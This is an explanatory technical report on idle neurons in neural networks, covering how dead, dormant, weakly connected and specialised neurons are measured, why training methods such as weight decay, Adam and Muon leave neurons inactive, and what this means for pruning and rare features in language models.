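# Dormant, weakly connected and specialised neurons in neural networks: pruning, rare features and the difficulty of changing them

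## Neurons, connections and the ways a neuron can be idle

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on through a second set of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The neurons in a trained network contribute very unequally to its output. Some stay at zero on every input that researchers try, some become active only on rare inputs such as a single surname, and some have weights so small that they pass on almost nothing.

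Neurons described as idle fall into four overlapping groups. People often treat them as one group and assume either that they are useless or that removing them would cost the network special features. A dead neuron never activates, or contributes nothing measurable, on a large and varied dataset. A dormant neuron has an average activation close to zero compared with the rest of its layer, though it may still fire on rare inputs. A weakly connected neuron has small combined incoming and outgoing weights, so it passes on little even when it fires. A specialised neuron responds to a narrow set of inputs, such as one word or one class of image. A neuron that detects a rare surname, for example, is specialised and, judged by its average activation, dormant, while its weights may be large or small.

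The distinctions matter most for pruning, which permanently removes weights or whole neurons from a network to make it smaller and reduce the compute needed to run it. *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text* (Gupta and Agrawal, 2020) separates unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, from structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, blocks of weights or layers.

### The hidden layer of a transformer

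Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one, called the residual stream. Attention blocks add information from other tokens to this vector. Feed-forward blocks, which work on each token separately, add the results of their own computation. In this report, "neurons" are the units in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block.

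Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write out the arithmetic for a whole layer. For a single neuron it comes to two steps:

activation: a = σ(w·x + b)

contribution to the residual stream: a × v

Here x is the neuron's input vector, w holds its incoming weights, b is a constant called the bias, σ is the activation function and v holds the outgoing weights. The incoming weights and bias determine which inputs activate the neuron, while the outgoing weights determine how its activation affects later parts of the network.

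The simplest activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero, so a neuron fires exactly when its output is above zero. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), which studied the ReLU-based OPT models, describes a firing neuron as adding its outgoing weights, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, while a silent neuron adds nothing. Newer models mostly use smoother functions such as GELU or SiLU, which give small non-zero values for many negative inputs. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these models have no activations of exactly zero, so anyone counting firings in them has to choose a threshold.

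Many of them also use a more complicated hidden layer called SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted gated design and gives Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of incoming weights, a gate g and an "up" set u, and its activation for an input x is SiLU(g·x) × (u·x). The neuron can be quiet because the gate term, SiLU(g·x), is close to zero or because u·x is small.

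### Neurons and features

A neuron is a part of the network, while a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Neurons and features do not necessarily match one to one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case, in which a neuron's activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Manipulating that neuron pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader.

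One explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. This causes interference, because reading out one feature also picks up some of the others. Suppose a single number represents two features, with the first pushing it up and the second pushing it down. A ReLU recovers the first feature from the number, and a ReLU applied to the negated number recovers the second. This fails only when both features occur together, and if each occurs independently on 1 input in 1,000, that happens once in a million inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that as two such features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of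 their variation, while a linear readout misses at least half of each.

Rare features interfere little when they share neurons, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls them natural candidates for superposition. A rare feature may therefore have no neuron of its own to find, keep or prune. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues note that features with perfectly separate directions also produce them if those directions are rotated relative to the neurons.

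### Five measurements

Researchers can measure five properties of a single neuron: the size of its weights, how often it fires, how narrowly it responds, how much removing it changes the network's output on average, and how much removing it changes the output on the inputs where it fires. The same neuron can score very high on some of these measures and very low on others.

Researchers usually summarise the size of a neuron's weights with a norm, a single number that gives the length of a list of weights treated as a vector. Gurnee and colleagues add the squared norm of the incoming weights to the squared norm of the outgoing ones. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights, penalises the same sum.

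The firing rate is the share of inputs or tokens on which the neuron is active. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of hidden activations are exactly zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and a squared version of ReLU, so the average firing rate is about 7%. Being inactive most of the time is therefore normal. A measured rate of zero is harder to interpret. Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens through the OPT models and found that in some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, over 70% of neurons never fired. They call these neurons dead, but acknowledge that some may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the test. This caution is justified, because a neuron that fires on one token in 100 million would probably not fire in a test of that length.

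Selectivity describes which inputs activate a neuron, regardless of how many there are. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measures it in image classifiers as (m − r)/(m + r), where m is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most and r is its mean activation over all other classes. The index is 1 for a ReLU neuron that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all. It misses some information, since a neuron that carries a little information about every class scores low. Because the index is a ratio, it also doesn't depend on the absolute size of the activations, so a neuron with tiny activations and negligible outgoing weights can still be perfectly selective.

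The remaining two measurements use ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with a fixed value and measuring what changes. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the neuron's mean activation. This shifts the residual stream by the difference between the mean and the actual activation, times the neuron's outgoing weights. The neuron's score is the absolute change in the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token), averaged over tokens. Taking the absolute value stops improvements on some tokens from cancelling damage on others.

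This kind of average is bound to be small for a neuron that rarely fires. Setting a ReLU neuron to zero changes nothing on inputs where it was already zero, so its average effect equals the share of inputs on which it fires multiplied by its mean effect on those inputs. Rare firing also makes the effect hard to measure. Liu, Wang and Li used 25,088 tokens, and a neuron that fires on 1 in 10,000 tokens would fire only two or three times in an ordinary sample of that size.

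Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, show how misleading average accuracy can be. They trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to distinguish 365 kinds of place, then removed single units. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, the loss on youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points.

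Both kinds of ablation can also understate a neuron's importance when others do the same job, so a near-zero result for one neuron is weak evidence that it does nothing. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next token by 0.42 on average, from an average of 0.57 before the removal.

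### Why one side's weights cannot measure connection

In a ReLU network, small incoming weights or small outgoing weights alone don't show that a neuron is weakly connected, because one set can be scaled up and the other down without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum, including its bias, is 0.3 on some input and its single outgoing weight is 2. It contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the sum becomes 3, ReLU passes it through unchanged, and the contribution is still 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Inputs that gave a negative sum still do, so the neuron outputs zero on the same inputs as before.

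The same exchange works for any positive factor. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, used factors between 0.01 and 100 to test pruning scores on functionally identical networks. When neurons were scored by the variance of their activations, the sets kept in different networks overlapped hardly more than random sets would. When that variance was multiplied by the squared norm of the neuron's outgoing weights, the same neurons were kept every time.

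A sensible measure of a neuron's connection has to combine its incoming weights (with the bias) and its outgoing weights in a way that rescaling doesn't affect. If both sides have norm 1, multiplying one by 10 and dividing the other by 10 raises the sum of the squared norms from 2 to 100.01, but their product stays at 1. A norm of zero on either side is informative by itself, because rescaling can't change it. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) states that a neuron can be removed without changing the function if its outgoing weights are all zero, or if its incoming weights and bias are all zero.

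How far the argument applies to other networks depends on the activation function. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, shows that the exchange is exact for ReLU but not for GELU, and that in SwiGLU it is exact between the "up" weights and the outgoing weights if the gate is unchanged. So in SwiGLU, the most common current design, small outgoing weights may also be offset by large "up" weights. Kim also warns that networks computing the same function canRespond differently to further training. When Kim rescaled pairs of weight matrices in a 123.8-million-parameter transformer, the loss barely changed at the restart, but after further training the model's predictions were clearly worse than those of an unedited copy.

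### Three example neurons

A constructed example shows how the measurements can give different results. Suppose three ReLU neurons, A, B and C, each have one outgoing weight and the same activation whenever they fire.

| Neuron | Firing rate | Activation when firing | Outgoing weight | Contribution when firing | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
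| B | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.0008 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

Averaged over all tokens, neuron B contributes about 1/300 as much as neuron A. B fires rarely but is strongly connected, and on the tokens where it fires, it contributes 16 times as much as A does when A fires. Neuron C fires as rarely as B, so the firing rate cannot distinguish them, but C is weakly connected. At its most active, C contributes 1/50 of A's usual amount and 1/800 of B's.

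B and C seem to differ in their outgoing weights, but rescaling C can remove the difference. If C's incoming weights and bias are divided by 200 and its outgoing weight is multiplied by 200, the outgoing weight becomes 2, the same as B's. C's activation falls to 0.005, so its contribution stays at 0.01. Even the contribution does not fully determine a neuron's importance, since later layers may amplify a small signal or discard a large one.

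Neurons of B's type occur in real models. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in every one. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their standard. These neurons typically fired less often and had larger weights than others in the same layer.

### The dormancy score

The best-known numerical test for idle neurons comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as follows:

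dormancy score = the neuron's mean absolute activation ÷ the average of that quantity over all neurons in its layer

A typical neuron scores around 1. A neuron counts as dormant when its score is at or below a chosen threshold, τ. With τ = 0, only neurons that output zero on every input in the sample count as dormant. Sokar and colleagues set τ to 0.1 for most of their experiments on reviving dormant neurons.

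In a wide layer made up mostly of neurons like A, the average activation is about 0.5. B scores 0.0008 and C 0.0002, so both are dormant by a large margin. Sokar and colleagues expect neurons with low activations to have less impact than neurons with high ones. That is reasonable as a statement about averages, but B is an exception on the tokens it responds to. The score also doesn't depend on outgoing weights, so rescaling can change whether a neuron counts as dormant. Multiplying B's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000 raises its score to 0.8 without changing the network's function.

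*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports further problems with the activation-based score in more complex networks. When several branches merge before the activation function, the final value does not reflect what each branch's neurons contributed. With activation functions other than ReLU, a value near zero does not necessarily mean that a neuron is inactive, and normalisation layers rescale the outputs that the score compares. The paper's replacement score uses the same ratio with gradients instead of activations, so it measures how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in the neuron's output. In a task where a simulated dog learns to walk, the activation-based score selected many neurons for resetting that could still learn well and missed others that could not.

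## How training leaves neurons dead or weakly connected

Training computes a gradient for every weight, meaning the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose, and then moves the weight a small step the other way. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. On a single input, the gradients for a ReLU neuron are:

gradient for the outgoing weights v: a × g

gradient for the incoming weights w: (g·v) × x if the neuron fires, and 0 if it doesn't

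Here a is the neuron's activation, x is its input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. When the neuron is silent on an input, the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, so a neuron that is silent on every training input stops learning. *Synaptic Stripping* (Whitaker and Whitley) gives a simple example. If all of a neuron's inputs are positive, all its incoming weights are negative and its bias is negligible, its weighted sum is always below zero. The neuron never fires, so its weights receive no gradient. It can recover only if earlier layers change its inputs enough to make it fire.

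A weakly connected neuron still learns, but more slowly. The gradient for its incoming weights scales with its outgoing weights v, so halving v halves that gradient. Small activations a also slow learning in the outgoing weights, because their gradient scales with a.

Weight decay keeps shrinking a neuron's weights after its gradients have fallen to zero. In AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, every weight shrinks at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. With a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, that fraction is 1 in 10,000, so a dead neuron keeps only about 5% of its original weights after 30,000 steps. If the bias shrinks at the same rate, the weighted sum moves towards zero but never changes sign, so the neuron stays dead. A neuron that died with large weights can therefore finish training with tiny ones, and those tiny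 weights are not evidence that it detects a rare feature.

### Why neurons die early and rarely recover

Neurons die more easily than they revive. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 3,904 filters they count as neurons, on small photographs in ten classes. The number of inactive filters jumped early in training. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, over 99% of the filters that became inactive were still inactive at the end. With ordinary gradient descent plus momentum (a running average of recent gradients), the figure was about 75%.

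The paper's explanation starts from the noise in training. Each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so a live neuron's weights wander a little at random. If they wander into the region where the neuron never fires, the gradient vanishes and the noise vanishes with it, so the weights stay there. A simple model of this has a single weight that starts at a distance d from the boundary, moves purely at random and stops when it reaches the boundary. Its chance of still being active after time t, with learning rate η, is

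erf(d / √(2ηt))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. For d = 1, the chance is 68% when ηt = 1 and 8% when ηt = 100. Real networks don't go on losing neurons in this way, because the gradients and their noise shrink as the loss falls, and the number of dead neurons levels off.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested the role of noise in neuron death by training a small network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Updates that used only the noisy part of the gradient killed about as many neurons as ordinary training. Random noise applied to all neurons, including dead ones, killed far fewer because it could also revive dead neurons. In ResNet-18, higher learning rates and smaller batches, which both make training noisier, increased the number of dead filters, as did wider layers and stronger penalties on the weights.

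A network can have many dead neurons without obvious harm. Whitaker and Whitley trained a simple image classifier with eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and 6,052 of the 8,192 neurons were dead by the end. They then trained the same design again, removing the most negative tenth of each dead neuron's incoming weights after every pass through the data. This left only 248 dead neurons, but accuracy was almost the same, at 54.04% compared with 54.08% for the first network. The first network evidently had more neurons than it could use, and there is no sign that its dead neurons would have held features it needed.

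### Rarity against weight decay

These effects don't depend on what a neuron would have detected, but weight decay puts rare features at a particular disadvantage. Its penalty applies at every step, while a feature helps only on inputs that contain it.

A small model makes this exact. Suppose a linear neuron has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, so that it contributes ab when its feature is present and nothing otherwise. The feature occurs on a fraction p of inputs, and on those inputs the ideal contribution is a positive number t. Training with weight decay of strength λ minimises

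(p/2)(ab − t)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²)

The first term is the error, averaged over all inputs, and the second is the penalty on the weights. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each weight is zero:

pb(ab − t) + λa = 0

pa(ab − t) + λb = 0

Multiplying the top equation by a and the bottom one by b, then subtracting, gives a² = b², so the two weights have the same size. Opposite signs lead only to a = b = 0. With equal signs, either both weights are zero or

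ab = t − λ/p

This second solution exists only if p is greater than λ/t, and then it is the minimum. For rarer features the minimum is at zero, and the neuron vanishes. With t = 1 and λ = 0.001, the cutoff is at 1 input in 1,000:

| Share of inputs with the feature (p) | Contribution at the minimum (ab) | Growth rate of small weights (pt − λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
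| 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.0011 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | negative |

The cutoff is sharp because the minimum penalty on a pair of weights is proportional to their contribution. A contribution c adds at least λc to the penalty, with the minimum reached when both weights equal √c. As the contribution grows from zero, the error initially falls at a rate of pt. If pt is below λ, even a tiny contribution increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error.

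Weak connections therefore appear only for features within a narrow range of rarity. In this example, the contribution is positive but below half its target only when p is between 0.001 and 0.002. It is positive but below a tenth of the target only when p is between 0.001 and about 0.00111. A weakly connected neuron that holds a useful rare feature should be unusual, because common features get strong neurons and very rare ones get none.

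The size of the target, t, matters as much as the feature's frequency. If a feature appears in 1 input in 2,000, its neuron contributes nothing when t = 1 but contributes 10 − 2 = 8 when t = 10. A rare feature can therefore have a strongly connected neuron if it makes a large difference to the output. The shared GPT-2 neurons described by Gurnee and colleagues fit this pattern, since they fire rarely and have large weights.

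A neuron for a rare feature may also have small weights because training stopped while they were still growing. When a and b are equal and close to zero, they grow at a rate proportional to pt − λ, which is 99 times larger at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.002.

The calculation is an illustration, and it omits several things that matter in real networks, including the activation function and superposition. A ReLU neuron that starts out inactive on inputs containing the feature gets no gradient from them, however valuable the feature would be. Superposition lets a rare feature share neurons whose weights are already kept large by common features.

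The third is the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose a weight's gradient is g on a fraction p of steps and zero on the rest. Its average gradient is pg, but its root-mean-square gradient is √p × g, so if the running estimate covers many steps, the average update is proportional to √p. With ordinary gradient descent, it is proportional to p. If p is 1/10,000, √p is 1/100, so Adam can favour rare features compared with ordinary gradient descent. AdamW applies weight decay separately, after the division. The cutoff of λ/t does not carry over to either optimiser.

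### What happens to rare tokens

Language models allow a partial test of this, because some tokens are many thousands of times more common than others. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained transformers with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using AdamW with weight decay from 0 to 2. In one set of runs, raising weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary average training loss from 0.051 to 0.068. An average that weighted every distinct token equally rose from 0.066 to 0.163. The loss increased mostly on rare tokens, as the linear model predicts, so the ordinary average showed little of the increase.

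The effect was small at more usual settings. At a decay strength of 0.1, the equal-weight loss was 0.070, barely higher than without decay. Even at a strength of 1, the model predicted 98.7% of training tokens correctly when each distinct token counted equally, compared with 98.8% without decay. The models had almost memorised a small dataset, and decay made them less confident about rare tokens but only slightly less accurate.

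Pinto and colleagues also derive a cutoff, using a simplified model in which every training example has its own freely adjustable features instead of features computed by a network. With N examples and V distinct tokens, the model learns nothing about a token that occurs at most this many times as the next token:

λ₁ × λ₂ × N² × (V − 1)/V

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of the penalties on the output weights and the features, respectively. Doubling both penalties quadruples the cutoff, whereas in the linear neuron doubling λ only doubles it. Both models have a cutoff because, for a rare enough item, the penalty on the weights exceeds the gain in accuracy. But the experiments measured predictions, not hidden neurons, so they don't show whether the affected tokens had weakly connected neurons or none.

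Language models can learn to give rare tokens too little probability even without weight decay. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) traces this to how Adam and the related optimiser RMSProp scale their steps. A language model gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient pushes a rare token's logit down slightly whenever a different token comes next, and up strongly when the rare token does. In ordinary gradient descent, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's frequency. RMSProp divides each gradient by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. This divisor jumps as soon as the rare token appears, which shrinks the upward push, and then fades, which magnifies the downward pushes that follow.

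For RMSProp, with a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives where the predicted probability settles when the intervals are long:

predicted probability ÷ true frequency = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB)

Here q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in a batch and β₂ sets how slowly old gradients fade from the running estimate. The ratio is 0.975 when κ is 0.1, 0.77 when κ is 1 and 0.03 when κ is 10. The learning rate does not affect the ratio.

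Kar also trained a small language model on artificial data with known token frequencies. With Adam and β₂ = 0.95, the model's probabilities for rare tokens were typically about a fifteenth of their frequencies in the training data. With β₂ = 0.999, they were about 94% of those frequencies. Adding weight decay of 0.1 to the β₂ = 0.95 run raised the probabilities to about a tenth of the training frequencies, which suggests that weight decay does not always harm rare items.

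The effect is probably slight in the main training of large models. With β₂ = 0.95 and 4 million tokens per batch, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about 1 in 80 million. It could matter more in later training with small batches.

It also does not transfer directly to hidden neurons, because it depends on small opposing gradients between appearances of the token, and a silent ReLU neuron gets no gradient from the prediction error. But a weight penalty can supply the opposing gradient if it is part of the loss, rather than a separate step as in AdamW. Adam then rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that putting the penalty in the loss killed more neurons than separate decay of the same strength.

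### Drift towards negative weights

Training can start pushing neurons towards inactivity before a network has learned anything about its data. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) prove that in a newly initialised ReLU network, the average gradient with respect to an active neuron's weighted sum is positive, so training pushes the sum down. This happens because the later layers are still random and an active neuron mainly adds noise to the output. Reducing its activation reduces that noise and therefore the loss. Inputs from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, so training lowers the sum by making the incoming weights more negative, and more sums fall below zero.

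The same drift appeared when the researchers trained a network on random inputs with random targets, where there were no rare features to learn. In GPT-nano, a very small language model, the drift left nearly 90% of ReLU activations at zero. That figure counts activations, not dead neurons, so every neuron could still fire on some inputs. But the drift moves neurons closer to the boundary beyond which they never fire, and the random-walk model predicts more deaths near that boundary. Normalisation that recentres the sums around zero largely prevents the drift.

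### Uneven updates under Muon

*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) explains how Muon, an optimiser that several developers now use for their largest language models, can give some neurons very small updates. The incoming weights of a hidden layer form a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input dimension. Muon replaces the matrix of recent gradients with the closest matrix whose columns all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. This evens out the update across input directions, but not necessarily across neurons.

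Suppose a layer has 8,192 neurons and 2,048 input dimensions. Muon's update then has one row per neuron and 2,048 perpendicular columns of length 1. The squared lengths of the rows add up to the same total as those of the columns, 2,048, so the average row has a squared length of 1/4. Some rows can be much longer and others close to zero. In a square matrix, perpendicular columns of length 1 force every row to have length 1 too.

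Dewulf and colleagues show that neurons with small gradients get small updates. If a neuron's row of recent gradients has length ε, the squared length of its update is at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the gradient matrix (the least that the matrix stretches any input direction). If ε is a tenth of σ, for example, the squared length is at most 1/100. The neuron then changes little, contributes little to the output and continues to receive small gradients. Adam is less prone to this loop because it scales each weight's step by that weight's own gradient history.

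In the researchers' own models, the neurons split into two groups. Updates to the incoming weights were near the average size in one group and near zero in the other. The split formed early and then changed little. The outgoing weights were uneven too, and the paper suggests that neurons with tiny incoming updates also get small gradients for their outgoing weights. If so, Muon can leave a neuron with weak incoming and outgoing connections even when no rare feature is involved.

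One remedy is to rescale every row of the update to the same length. In a model with 340 million parameters, this eliminated the dead neurons and lowered the loss on held-out text from 2.591 to 2.561. But rescaling also leaves the columns no longer perpendicular, so a new optimiser, Aurora, alternates between equalising the rows and making the columns perpendicular again until both conditions nearly hold. Its advantage over Muon grew with the width of the hidden layers.

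The benefit of having more live neurons is less clear in larger models. In models with 1.1 billion parameters, Aurora averaged 57.2% on eight benchmarks and Muon 56.0%, but almost all of the difference came from one benchmark, MMLU, which tests general knowledge. Simple row rescaling also prevents dead neurons, but it scored slightly below Muon, averaging 55.5%.

Dewulf and colleagues then looked for dead neurons in two openly released models that other developers had trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if it met both of these conditions:

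- Its squared update length was below 1% of the average, for both the gate and the "up" weights.
- Its typical activation was below 5% of the median for its layer.

Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, had between 5,626 and 5,633 dead neurons out of 524,288 (about 1%), depending on the dataset. Nearly all of them were in the first ten layers. Laguna-XS.2 had about 2,340 dead neurons out of 8,192 (28.5%) in its first layer. Its later layers consist of many small sub-networks called experts, whose matrices have more columns than rows. The researchers found high neuron use in these layers, as their theory predicts.

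The dead neurons in Rnj-1 were almost exactly the same across two collections of web text, a set of code and a set of mathematics. The paper's text puts the overlap at 99.7%, while its breakdown by dataset gives 99.8% to 99.9%, an unexplained discrepancy too small to matter in practice. These neurons therefore didn't appear dead on ordinary prose just because they specialised in code or mathematics. They could still respond to something absent from all four datasets. The researchers call this check preliminary, partly because a neuron that already represents a stable feature may also receive small updates.

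### Penalties on activations

Developers sometimes train neurons to output zero more often, because hardware can skip the calculations for activations of zero. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues did this in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) with an L1 penalty, which adds to the loss in proportion to the size of each activation. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and ReLU gates, the recommended penalty cut the average number of active neurons per token from 911 to 29, out of 5,632 in each layer. It also left more than 30% of neurons inactive. Most of this happened in about the first 1,000 of 30,000 training steps.

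In principle, this penalty doesn't single out rare features as weight decay does. Suppose a neuron's outgoing weight is fixed at 1 and its activation on its feature is h. With a penalty of strength c, training minimises

(p/2)(h − t)² + pch

The solution is h = t − c whenever t is larger than c, and it does not depend on p. The neuron incurs the penalty only when it fires, so making a feature rarer reduces the average penalty and the average benefit in the same proportion. The penalty therefore removes features that help too little on the inputs where they occur, however common those inputs are. In practice, the models also had ordinary weight decay, which again puts rare features at a disadvantage.

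The 30% figure may include some neurons that still fire, but very rarely. Cetin and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if it stayed silent for one training step, or about 1 million tokens. A neuron that fires on 1 token in 10 million would count as dead in about nine steps out of ten.

Losing these neurons had little effect on average performance. With the penalty, accuracy over seven tasks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%, and the loss rose from 2.255 to 2.297. The researchers then tried reviving dead neurons by mixing a little random noise into their gate weights after every step, much as reinforcement-learning researchers reset dormant neurons. This almost eliminated dead neurons while keeping the average number of active neurons per token at 29. Accuracy rose to 46.6%, but the loss was almost unchanged at 2.298. The small rise in loss therefore seems to come from the penalty itself rather than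 the dead neurons.

Delaying the penalty also kept most neurons from dying. The researchers trained without it for 5,000 steps and then raised it gradually over another 5,000. But this model ended with 108 active neurons per token, despite a much stronger final penalty, and so lost most of the speedup.

### Neuron death as a pruning method

If dead neurons contribute nothing, a developer can encourage neurons to die during training and delete them as they do. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues built a pruning method on this idea, called Demon Pruning. It works mainly by penalising the scaling factors in the network's normalisation layers, which pulls the neurons' weighted sums towards zero. The penalty rises early in training and then falls, so that the surviving neurons can recover. The method also applies a small amount of random noise to live neurons only, which kills some of those already close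 to dying. Every 1,000 steps, it deletes the dead neurons.

They tested Demon Pruning on ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, using ImageNet photographs. Trained with Adam, the full network reached 74.98% accuracy. With about 80% of the weights removed, Demon Pruning reached 71.52%, while the best competing method that also removes whole neurons reached 68.67%. With about 90% removed, the figures were 66.34% and 64.20%. Training with Demon Pruning took 81% as long as training the full network when about 80% of the weights were removed, and 61% as long when about 90% were removed. When gradient descent with momentum was used instead of Adam, the method's advantage was much smaller or absent.

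Deleting neurons that are already dead appears harmless. In ResNet-18, deleting silent filters during training gave about the same accuracy as leaving them in place with a chance to revive. Forcing more neurons to die, however, reduced accuracy on ImageNet by 3.5 points at 80% pruning and by 8.6 points at 90%.

Those averages don't show which images the pruned networks got wrong, and the method could mistake specialised neurons for dead ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it checks activations on 2,048 training images, or about two per class if the sample is random. A filter that responds only to some images of one class could easily be silent on the whole sample, and the method would delete it.

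## What rarely firing neurons in language models respond to

A neuron that stays silent throughout a test may be dead, or the test may have contained nothing that it responds to. In language models, researchers can at least compare a neuron's silence with how often words and phrases occur, since these are easy to count.

In the best-known search for silent neurons, Voita and colleagues studied the OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT is now an old family, but its neurons use ReLU, which makes silent ones easy to identify. They tested the models on text that included Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, mathematics problems, medical abstracts and proceedings of the European Parliament. All the layers with many silent neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more silent neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often.

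Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with shallow patterns, such as individual words. These patterns are few enough that many of them can have their own neuron in a large model. Later layers handle finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so few of these distinctions can have their own neuron. If they are right, some silent neurons may detect patterns too rare to appear in the test data.

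However, ordinary neuron death would look much the same. If most weighted sums in a layer are far below zero, some of its neurons will fire rarely and others never, whether or not the silent ones represent anything. The OPT model with 350 million parameters is evidence for this explanation. It had no dead neurons and, unlike the other OPT models, it applies normalisation after each block instead of before. The rare patterns in its training text were presumably much the same, so the number of silent neurons depends at least partly on the network's design.

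### How much silence can rule out

Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction p of tokens, independently of one another. Its chance of staying silent on n tokens is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest firing rate that a silent test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A neuron that fires on average once every 6.7 million tokens has about a 5% chance of never firing in a test of 20 million tokens. According to Voita and colleagues, OPT's training data contained 180 billion tokens, and the same neuron would fire about 27,000 times on that much text.

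| Tokens in the test | Highest plausible firing rate | Firings in 180 billion tokens at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25,088 | 1 in 8,400 | 21 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 540,000 |
| 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 27,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 5,400 |

The limit is weaker for real text because tokens are not independent. A surname that appears once in a document usually appears again. If a neuron always fires ten times in any document where it fires at all, the test has a tenth as many chances to detect it, and the limit for 20 million tokens rises to about 1 in 670,000. A neuron that responds to a language absent from the test text will also stay silent however long the test is. Dewulf and colleagues partly addressed this problem by finding nearly the same dead neurons in web text, code and mathematics.

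Voita and colleagues found that some neurons fire only at certain positions in a passage, whatever the words. In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in the second layer each fire at their own set of positions, and together they cover the full length of 2,048 tokens. A neuron that fires only late in a long passage would look dead in a test that uses only short passages.

The length of a test also affects other comparisons between neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons in Pythia-6.9B with neurons in OPT-6.7B, using samples of 1,000 to 100 million tokens. The set of matched neurons became more stable as the sample grew. The main experiments used 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and compute.

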